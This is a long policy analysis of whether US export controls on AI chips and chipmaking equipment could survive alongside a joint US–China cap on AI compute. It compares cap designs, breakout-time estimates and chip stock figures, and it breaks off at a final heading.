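# Whether US chip export controls could survive alongside a joint US–China compute cap

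## What a compute cap would limit and what the export controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines used to make them. A compute cap would be an agreement limiting how much computing power each country may use to develop AI. No such agreement exists, but researchers and advocates have drafted versions, mostly because they fear that AI systems are gaining power faster than people are learning to control them.

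The export controls could in principle coexist with a joint compute cap, but together they would constrain China more than the United States. The cap would bind both countries, while the controls would continue to slow any Chinese breakout, the usual term for leaving or breaking a cap to build a more capable system before others can respond. Nothing comparable would slow an American breakout. Beijing might accept this imbalance to get the cap, or it might insist that Washington lift the controls first. Much depends on which kind of cap and which controls the two governments would be discussing.

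### Units of compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run (the process that produces a new model) is the total number of operations it takes. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten.

The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures hardware. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, and analysts express the computing power of other AI chips as a multiple of the H100's. The conversion is rough because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data.

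An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a well-run project might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H100 would need about 80 years to complete 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand would need about a month.

### What a cap could limit

The most developed proposal limits the size of training runs. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval, and it would monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

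These thresholds are low. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Training either one would have exceeded the ban's limit several times over, and neither was the strongest model of its day. The drafters chose a cautious figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They also expected the figure to become outdated, because better algorithms and data get more capability out of the same number of operations. A model trained at the limit some years from now could be far stronger than one trained at the limit in 2025, so the draft lets the parties adjust the thresholds and restricts some AI research.

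A limit on operations depends on the parties' ability to detect a secret run. The MIRI draft would therefore forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025). On the assumptions above, a hidden cluster of that size would pass the monitoring threshold in less than three weeks but would need about five years to reach the threshold for the ban.

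A cap could instead limit the total number of chips a country may hold, in H100-equivalents. MIRI's 16-chip rule governs where chips are located, not how many a country owns. A limit on holdings would be easier to verify than a limit on use, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can work out what the chips have been computing. It would still require an honest baseline declaration of each side's chips and sites. The same chips train new models and run existing ones for customers, so a ceiling low enough to slow development would also restrict ordinary services. And because the United States holds many more chips than China, a common ceiling would either force the United States to give up chips or be too high to constrain China.

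The newest idea limits the share of compute that goes into developing stronger models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out a version for companies rather than countries. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In the paper's example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for research that advances capabilities from 64% to 19%, and raises the share used for serving customers from 19% to 51%.

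Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development. They call the estimate rough. They think a year is probably too little to prevent disaster and want governments to use the time to prepare something more durable. They also acknowledge that "capabilities" research is hard to define precisely, which is a bigger problem between rival states than between a company and its auditor.

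Another drawback of applying a percentage cap to countries is that it would preserve the larger one's lead. Suppose, for illustration, that one country owns ten million H100-equivalents and another owns one million. At 15%, the first could use 1.5 million on stronger models and the second 150,000, so the first would keep its tenfold lead. A limit on run size would, at least on paper, stop both countries at the same number of operations per run.

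A limit on run size and a limit on the research share would both let each country keep its hardware. The chips that a country owns but may not use for AI development under the cap form its reserve, which it could use in a breakout. A larger reserve means a shorter breakout time, which is the time between deciding to break the cap and completing the forbidden system. Only a ceiling on holdings would reduce the reserve directly. The export controls also limit holdings, because they restrict how many chips China can accumulate whether or not a cap exists.

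### The controls in December 2026

The American restrictions consist of chip controls, which cover finished AI chips and remote access to them, and equipment controls, which cover the machines and parts for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes both sets of rules. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the most important toolmakers, have their own equipment restrictions. Washington has blocked advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since 2022 and has tightened the restrictions over time (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the expansion has come "in fits and starts" (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

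Export controls on chips reduce Chinese companies' supply of chips immediately, while controls on chipmaking machines reduce it over years, because Chinese factories produce fewer chips than they would have with those machines.

Most of the chip controls are licence requirements, so their effect depends heavily on how officials review applications. Until January 2026, officials applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed that to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The H200 has essentially the H100's processor with more memory, so it counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, or somewhat more in work that needs the memory. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters seeking this review must certify that supply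 in the United States is sufficient, have a third party in the United States test the chips, and check both their customers and anyone who might use the chips remotely.

China may buy chips of the H200 class with permission, but the controls were not relaxed for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or anything more powerful. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported on 19 September that the licensed chips were still not shipping, so these purchases should not be counted as Chinese compute until the chips arrive.

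For some years, the obvious way around the controls has been through third countries. Since November 2023, the licence requirement has depended on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary abroad needs a licence just as its parent does. The Bureau of Industry and Security restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But a Chinese firm could also rent computing time in someone else's data centre.

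The Commerce Department restricted that route on 16 November 2026, three days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will provide a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China. Officials will review applications case by case. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users.

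The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' own facilities there are exempt if the exporters file reports. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that was never enforced.

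Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" compute at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold comes to about 760 H100s at one data centre or across several linked ones. On the assumptions used earlier, 760 H100s would complete 10^24 FLOP in less than six weeks. A Chinese company could thus stay below the licensing threshold and still train a model at the limit MIRI would set for everyone. The licensing threshold is meant to keep frontier-scale computing out of Chinese hands, whereas MIRI's is meant to stop everyone well short of the frontier. So the November rule, though it looks strict, could not replace a cap as tight as MIRI's.

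The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments until 19 January 2027, and its details may still change. Other export controls may change too. Under a trade truce from the autumn of 2025, the United States and China each suspended some of their export-control measures, and the current extension expires on 10 January 2027.

The latest remarks from Washington point towards tighter controls. On 29 November the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett told CNN that the United States would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that Hassett expected more rigorous procedures for sales of next-generation chips, and that a senior Republican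 congressman expected bipartisan support for legislation. These remarks were made on television, though, and the rule of 16 November remains the last formal change.

### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced agreement on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Stan reported that the two sides signed nothing on AI.

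Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials held a first AI dialogue shortly before the next summit, in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Trump played down what might follow. On the day of the talks, he said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the visit to urge safeguards.

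The official results were modest. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI, which provides for a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House described the same two things but replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump now prefers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Two months later, his department and the National Security Council wrote the rule on remote access, according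 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which contains nothing else on AI. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the financial news site BigGo Finance, reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese readout, and the report doesn't explain what the guardrails would be, so it is weak evidence of anything beyond the September understandings. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal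 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Neither the US nor China has publicly proposed a limit on training runs, chips or research, and neither has offered to trade the export controls for one. The two governments have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other about incidents.

### What it would mean for the controls to survive

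If a cap did come under negotiation, "keeping the controls" could describe quite different arrangements.

Washington could sign the cap and keep its current export controls in American law, outside the agreement. It would remain free to change the controls at will, so China, in accepting this arrangement, would also be accepting any later changes by the Commerce Department. In 2026 alone, the department loosened the rules for the H200 in January and tightened those for remote access in November, and neither step needed Chinese consent.

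The United States could instead freeze the controls, keeping the existing restrictions and promising to add none. The parties would have to agree on what counts as an addition, because China may see a rule that the United States considers closing a loophole as an escalation. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls its new control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls", whereas China's commerce ministry responded to the rule with "strong dissatisfaction". A freeze would also affect China more as technology improved. If the limit stays at the H200 while Nvidia releases faster chips every year or two, the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy will grow even if the rule doesn't change. Keeping that gap constant would require Washington to allow China to buy better chips over time.

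The two governments could instead rewrite the controls as part of the agreement, so that restrictions would survive as obligations China had helped write. Washington might, for example, license chips for Chinese sites that inspectors monitor, but keep a snapback clause that would quickly restore the lifted restrictions if China broke the agreement. The MIRI draft includes its own export controls, which the coalition would apply jointly to keep chips and the means of making them under supervision.

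Chips and chipmaking machines fall under separate export rules. An agreement could therefore allow chip sales to monitored sites while leaving the restrictions on machines unchanged.

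## How the controls lengthen China's breakout time

Breakout time consists of preparation and computing. A country that decides to break the cap has to bring enough chips together, connect them, get rid of any monitoring equipment, and assemble the data and software for the run. How long the computing then takes depends on the size of the run and the hardware available:

breakout time = preparation time + FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

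The export controls mostly reduce the number of chips China has. They can also lengthen preparation, since a country short of the best chips has to build a cluster from whatever chips it has. They do not change the FLOP required, which limits how much time they can add.

### When a tenfold handicap matters

Suppose one country has a million H100-equivalents and another has 100,000, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the rate used earlier. The times below are illustrative. They leave out preparation time and assume every chip can work on the same run.

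| FLOP required | One million chips | 100,000 chips | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 hours | 3 days | under 3 days |
| 10^26 | 3 days | 29 days | 26 days |
| 10^27 | 29 days | 289 days | 260 days |

The smaller country always takes ten times as long to train a model, but a government trying to respond cares about the number of extra days. An extra 26 days for a 10^26 run leaves little time to confirm a violation and agree on a response, but an extra 260 days for a 10^27 run might be enough. Preparation time also reduces the ratio. If both countries need two months to prepare, a 10^26 run takes the larger country 63 days in total and the smaller one 89, only 1.4 times as long. A 10^27 run takes them 89 and 349 days.

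A tenfold handicap therefore matters much less when the forbidden system takes little compute to train, and recent evidence suggests that strong systems need less of it than most people thought. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP, because a threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable ones.

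In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough for dangerous work. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones. Nesov, an outsider to Anthropic, guesses that its best public model took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that a larger one, with training delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. The larger figure is probably more relevant here, because a country would hardly break an agreement to build something its rival already has. A training run of that size would take a million chips about six weeks, or 100,000 chips about 14 months.

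The FLOP required should also include experiments and failed attempts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training. A country that had to develop its own methods would need far more compute than the final training run uses, while one that had stolen or copied them could need little more than that run.

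### How many chips each country has

Neither government publishes a full count of chips, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates, mostly for the end of 2025. The most detailed estimate for China is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which Aqib Zakaria tried to count the chips Chinese companies had obtained through every channel.

| Channel | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
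|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates from Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulations based on reported smuggling |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Shipment data and company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres and tenders |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

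In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino started from demand, estimating how much computing China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also reached 2.8 million. Corvino called this the less precise of the two methods and acknowledged that both estimates might be wrong and agree only by coincidence.

The smaller sum, about 1.8 million chips from the first three rows, is the better starting point for assessing breakout, because the other million chips are in foreign data centres whose owners could cut off Chinese customers as soon as a breakout became known. Tang and Tran (2026) note in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that cloud companies can in principle revoke access in real time.

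Official Chinese figures are of the same order of magnitude. *China's AI compute centers* (Mengying Tao, 2025) cites 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025, equivalent to roughly 790,000 H100s, and a forecast of 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of that year. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a government speech that put the end-of-year total at 1,590 exaFLOPS, or about 1.6 million H100s if the speaker used the same number format.

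Even 1.8 million may overstate what China could use. Zakaria counts Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip of 2025, as 77% of an H100, based on its specifications. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia also does not service smuggled chips, which makes them harder to keep running in large clusters.

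The American total is much larger and rests on records of who bought chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates from Epoch's data that American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. It gives no range for the 16 million, but its range for the part that Chinese companies rent is 670,000 to 9 million, so wide that the amount is effectively unknown outside the cloud companies.

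On these figures, American companies own about nine times as much compute as there is in China. Moving the rented million to the Chinese side lowers the ratio to about five. Dan Wang estimates a ratio of roughly seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026).

The yearly additions are even more lopsided. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the year's sales would be about one and a half times all previous sales combined, or some 30 million H100-equivalents. American companies would take more than 20 million of them if their share stayed the same.

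McGuire's median case for Chinese production in 2026 is one million Huawei chips, half of them 910Cs and half a newer model with less processing power. At Zakaria's conversion rate, that is less than 770,000 H100-equivalents. Other Chinese designers supplied about a fifth of the domestic compute in Zakaria's count, so the national total might be around one million H100-equivalents. McGuire also gives a deliberately generous case with twice as many Huawei chips. McGuire wants the controls to stay, which could bias these figures, but a later estimate by Epoch AI's researchers is close to the generous case. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

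Imports could quickly change the Chinese figure. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January licensing policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s, which would roughly double China's additions for a year.

Chip controls limit the stock of chips China would have on the day it broke the cap, while equipment controls limit how fast it could add to that stock or replace it. How much each kind of control slows a breakout depends on which chips China uses.

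### Taking over monitored chips

In an open breakout, China would expel the inspectors and use its whole declared stock of chips for the forbidden training run. With 1.8 million H100-equivalents, a 10^27 FLOP run would take 16 days, and a 10^28 FLOP run would take 161 days.

Comparing this with a China that could buy more chips shows how much the controls contribute. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in a year. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, China's stock would rise to 4.8 million, and the two runs would take 6 and 60 days. The controls therefore add about ten days to the smaller run, though preparation could easily take longer than that, and more than three months to the larger one.

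These calculations wrongly treat a country's entire stock of chips as one machine. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas argues that national totals matter less than how much compute a country can concentrate in one project. On this view, China need not match the American total if it can gather enough chips for a single laboratory to keep up. This is a fair criticism of analyses that only compare the two countries' totals.

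Concentrating the chips takes time, though. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, and puts its computing power at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. China would have to move chips between sites or train one model across several, using a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips that run different software. If it could use only the roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei had supplied, the 10^27 run would take 41 days instead of 16. The chip controls help to produce this mixture, and the extra preparation it requires may matter as much as the reduction in China's total computing power.

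The equipment controls would add almost nothing to China's breakout time once an open breakout had begun. Chips take months to make, so new ones would arrive too late for a run of a few weeks. The controls' effect would come from having reduced the number of Chinese-made chips in the stock when the cap began.

### Using hidden chips

A secret breakout would use chips that China had left out of its baseline declaration. Smuggled chips are the obvious candidates because there is no record of their legal sale to China. Zakaria's median estimate of 452,000 is lower than the 660,000 in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI also compared customs records, in which China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion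 of smuggled chips.

If China could hide all 660,000 and run them together, it would complete 10^26 FLOP in about four days and 10^27 in 44. Hiding that many would be hard, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would be looking for large clusters and their power supplies. But Harithas suggests that China could place clusters at aluminium smelters or near large dams, where heavy electricity use looks normal, and that the United States might not learn of a major advance until one or two years later.

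A smaller cluster is easier to hide but slower. With 10,000 chips, a 10^26 FLOP run would take 289 days and a 10^27 FLOP run nearly eight years. Chip controls are most useful against a secret project when they limit the number of good chips China can set aside and so push it towards a longer run, during which somebody may defect, leak or notice the electricity use. They help much less if the dangerous system needs only 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would finish in about a month. The controls also encourage smuggling, which adds to the unrecorded chips that inspectors would later have to find.

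China could also use rented chips, as long as their owners don't know what the customer is doing. Before the November rule on remote access, these rentals looked set to grow quickly. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relayed a forecast from the South China Morning Post that foreign cloud compute available to China would rise from one million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

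The new rule should reduce that, but a customer could divide its work among several providers. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a job could run on about ten clusters, monitoring thresholds might have to be ten times lower. Even if the work divided perfectly, ten separate data centres, each just below the November rule's limit of about 760 H100s, would take a little over a year to complete 10^26 FLOP, so renting compute on that scale would be a slow way to break a cap.

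The equipment controls matter less here, though they do limit how many chips a Chinese factory could make off the books.

### Building new chips

China would have to rely on new production if the agreement had left it with few chips, or if other governments had disabled the monitored ones. The equipment controls would then be the main thing slowing its breakout.

The basic formula must change here because the number of chips grows during the run. If a country starts with no chips and adds p chips every second, each performing r useful operations a second, it will have completed r × p × t² ÷ 2 operations after t seconds. Completing F operations therefore takes √(2F ÷ (r × p)) seconds.

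At one million H100-equivalents a year, roughly China's output in McGuire's median case, the calculation gives 46 days for 10^26 FLOP and 145 days for 10^27. If China could make four million a year, the second figure would only halve, to 73 days, because the time is inversely proportional to the square root of output. These times start when the first finished chips leave the factory and assume that each chip is put to use immediately, so the real times would be longer.

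According to McGuire, the equipment controls keep output down because SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot get the machines for the most advanced processes. It remains at 7 nanometres, the generation of technology that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. A shortage of memory also limits output. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked enough of the fast memory that Washington has restricted since December 2024. A hidden supply of memory would therefore let China finish chips faster than would be expected from its factories' output.

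Some of Huawei's past output also overstates what China can make by itself. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. McGuire thinks most or even all of the 910B and 910C chips may contain these dies. If so, Chinese factories could not rebuild the existing stock as fast as Huawei accumulated it.

### Whether Chinese chipmaking will wear down the brake

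Critics of the controls argue that they push China to develop its own chip industry and so become less effective over time. Some of the evidence supports this. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warned that relying too heavily on restrictions encourages rival supply chains, and noted that one Chinese state fund was putting close to $100 billion into chips. By July 2026, Chinese companies had more than half of their home market for AI chips, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). SMIC reached 7 nanometres in 2022 with older machines that many experts had thought inadequate, and in September 2026 Huawei presented a faster schedule for new chips.

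Total output is a better measure than market share of how much the controls slow Chinese chipmaking. Chinese firms' share of the domestic market rises whenever Washington or Beijing keeps Nvidia's chips out, even if Chinese factories produce no more than before. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to match Nvidia's total output by 2030, because the controls constrain its most important ways of scaling up.

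It is also unclear how much of China's effort the controls have caused. Tang and Tran saw no sign that reopening H200 sales had changed Beijing's plans. Chinese officials were reportedly approving some imports only if the buyers also bought a minimum number of domestic chips. This evidence is early, because Tang and Tran wrote within weeks of the policy change, but it suggests that relaxing the chip controls now would not end Chinese substitution.

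The objection applies more strongly to the chip controls than to the equipment controls. Restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers it might otherwise have lost, while restricting chipmaking equipment makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. The United States would therefore weaken the controls' delaying effect fastest by keeping the chip controls and lifting the equipment controls, because Chinese chipmakers would then have both a protected market and the tools to serve it.

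A better reason to expect the controls to delay breakout less over time is that Huawei could make more chips even if China doesn't catch up. In McGuire's median case, Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's by 2027, while the number of chips it makes rises from 400,000 in 2025 to two million. The falling percentage may matter more for commercial competition, but the growing number of chips reduces the days China needs to break out, whatever Nvidia does.

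A compute cap would weaken the controls' effect on China's breakout time. McGuire and Harithas both expect the controls to have more effect over time because the largest training runs keep growing. McGuire puts that growth at an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Harithas thinks China can assemble a competitive cluster from assorted chips today but will fail once a single model requires millions of them. If a cap stopped the growth of frontier training, models might never require that many. China's stock of chips would keep growing unless the agreement also limited it, while the size of the training run needed to overtake the United States would stay about the same.

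Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for that run. The CNAS researchers cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips 289 days would take the same chips 29 days a little over two years later. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, so the drop may come sooner. Without research restrictions like those in the MIRI draft, the extra time the controls provide would shrink within a few years, even if the equipment controls worked perfectly.

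All these estimates assume that Washington keeps the controls roughly as they are. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) describes Washington as undecided between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the restrictions, with something in between more likely than either.

### American breakout time

The controls do not slow an American breakout. With the 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies owned at the end of 2025, a 10^27 run would take less than two days of computing and a 10^28 run about 18 days. These figures understate the time the United States would need, since its chips are also spread over many sites and some are abroad. If anything, the controls shorten American breakout time slightly, because American buyers can get the chips that Nvidia cannot sell to China.

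If each country needed a month to prepare, the United States would finish a 10^27 run in 32 days and China in 46, a difference of two weeks. For a 10^28 run, the United States would finish in 48 days and China in 191.

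## Whether China would gain from a cap with the controls still in place

China currently faces the export controls while nothing limits American AI development. If a cap that left the controls in place would make China better off than it is now, China has a reason to sign it. Beijing might prefer a cap that also removed the controls, which is a reason to bargain for one. But that preference would justify refusing the lesser deal only if the better one were obtainable.

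### The four combinations

There may or may not be a cap, and the controls may stay or go.

| Arrangement | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, controls stay (the present) | Free to use all its compute against a rival short of chips | Free to use all its compute, but short of chips |
| Cap, controls stay | Gives up some AI development, while China remains slow to break out | Gains from American restraint, but cannot easily add chips |
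| Cap, controls lifted | Gives up some AI development and lets its rival build a reserve | Gains from American restraint and can buy chips |
| No cap, controls lifted | Keeps its freedom but stops slowing its rival | Can race with better hardware |

China would generally be better off without the export controls, whether or not there were a cap. It might gain less from access to finished chips than to chipmaking machines, because Beijing's aim, as Rhodium Group notes, is self-reliance.

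American preferences vary more. A government interested only in its lead would keep the controls and reject a cap. One that worried about AI's dangers might put a cap with the controls first, and China's best strategy would then depend on Washington's second choice. If Washington preferred a cap without the controls to no cap at all, Beijing could hold out and might get them lifted. If Washington preferred no cap to lifting the controls, holding out would leave China with the controls and no cap, as it is now.

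Beijing cannot easily tell which of these governments it faces, because Washington would gain from seeming unyielding in either case. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the harm of war. One of his two main answers was that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. The same problem could prevent a cap that both governments would prefer to no cap.

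### What different caps would change

Suppose the United States can use 100 units of compute for AI development and China can use 10. The controls stay, and a cap limits how much compute each country may use but not how much it may own.

| | American use | Chinese use | Ratio of use | American reserve | Chinese reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | 10 | 10:1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 80 | 80 | 10 | 8:1 | 20 | 0 |
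| Cap of 20 | 20 | 10 | 2:1 | 80 | 0 |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 5 | 1:1 | 95 | 5 |

A cap of 20 would bind only the United States, which would have to withdraw four-fifths of its compute from AI development while China kept using all of its own. China would have to admit inspectors and accept a limit that might constrain it later, but it would not have to cut its AI development now. If the United States cheated, China would be roughly where it would have been without a cap.

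A cap of 5 looks fairer than the looser cap because it permits both countries equal use, but it would require China to halve its own AI development. If the United States cheated, China would have done so for nothing. China therefore needs more confidence in American compliance to accept the tight cap than to accept the looser one.

A mild cap would do little for China. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings objects that this treats the current dialogue as if it were an arms-control negotiation, but McGuire's terms are still a useful guide to what supporters of the controls might accept. If "modest" meant something like the cap of 80, China would open its data centres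 to inspection and still face an eightfold disadvantage. If the American government insisted on keeping the controls, it would probably have to accept a tighter limit on itself to make the deal worthwhile for China.

These figures also change as both countries add chips. Suppose each doubles its stock every year under a cap of 20 units per country. After one year China owns 20 units and can use as much as the United States. After two years the United States owns 400 units and China owns 40. Each still uses 20, which leaves the United States with 380 in reserve and China with 20. Without a cap, the United States would use ten times as much as China throughout.

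The example leaves out the models each country has already trained. American companies would enter the agreement with stronger models, and equal compute use from then on would not immediately remove that lead.

### An allowance China cannot fill

Under the cap of 20, China could legally use ten more units than it has, but while the controls lasted, the Commerce Department would have a large say in whether China ever obtained them. The United States would keep developing AI at twice China's scale, even though the agreement set the same cap for both countries.

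If the controls left China unable to fill its allowance, its complaint would largely be about fairness, since the unused allowance would leave it no worse off than it is today. That complaint could still lead China to reject the cap. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib think China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap of 20 units might look like such a deal if Beijing expected the controls to hold its stock near 10 for good.

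Washington could settle this complaint with a fairly small concession, by allowing China to buy ten more units. Both countries would then use 20 units. China would have no reserve, because the cap would let it use all the chips it owned, but with twice as many chips it could still break out sooner.

China would no longer have this complaint under the cap of 5, because it would own more compute than it was allowed to use for AI development. It would have to justify any request for more chips by other uses, such as serving the customers of existing models. Those uses may be genuine, but the chips would also add to China's reserve, so Washington would have more reason to suspect such requests the tighter the cap was.

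### A rival with a larger reserve

China would also object that, under a cap of 5 units, the United States would hold 95 in reserve while China held 5. If both countries abandoned the agreement on the same day, they would return to the 100 and 10 units they had before signing.

That imbalance exists even without the cap. The United States can already use all 100 units every day, which is presumably worse for China than having 95 of them barred from AI development. The larger US reserve is therefore a poor reason for China to prefer no cap, but it does make the cap less valuable to China than the equal limits suggest, because the benefit lasts only as long as Washington chooses to comply.

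A sudden American return to full use might also be more dangerous for China than a steady American lead. The United States could increase its AI development twentyfold from a cap of 5, while China could only double its own. By then, China might have slowed projects it would otherwise have pursued to keep up. If the agreement let companies use reserve chips to serve customers, American companies would also earn far more from theirs while the cap lasted.

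If the American reserve is what troubles Beijing, lifting the controls would be a slow and incomplete remedy. Ten more units for China would hardly affect this complaint, since the United States would still have 95 units in reserve and China would have 15. To match the American stock, China would need 90 more units than it has now, which it could not obtain quickly even if Washington lifted every restriction. A ceiling on holdings would do more, as would an American commitment to seal or dismantle part of the reserve.

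### Why promises about future power are hard to believe

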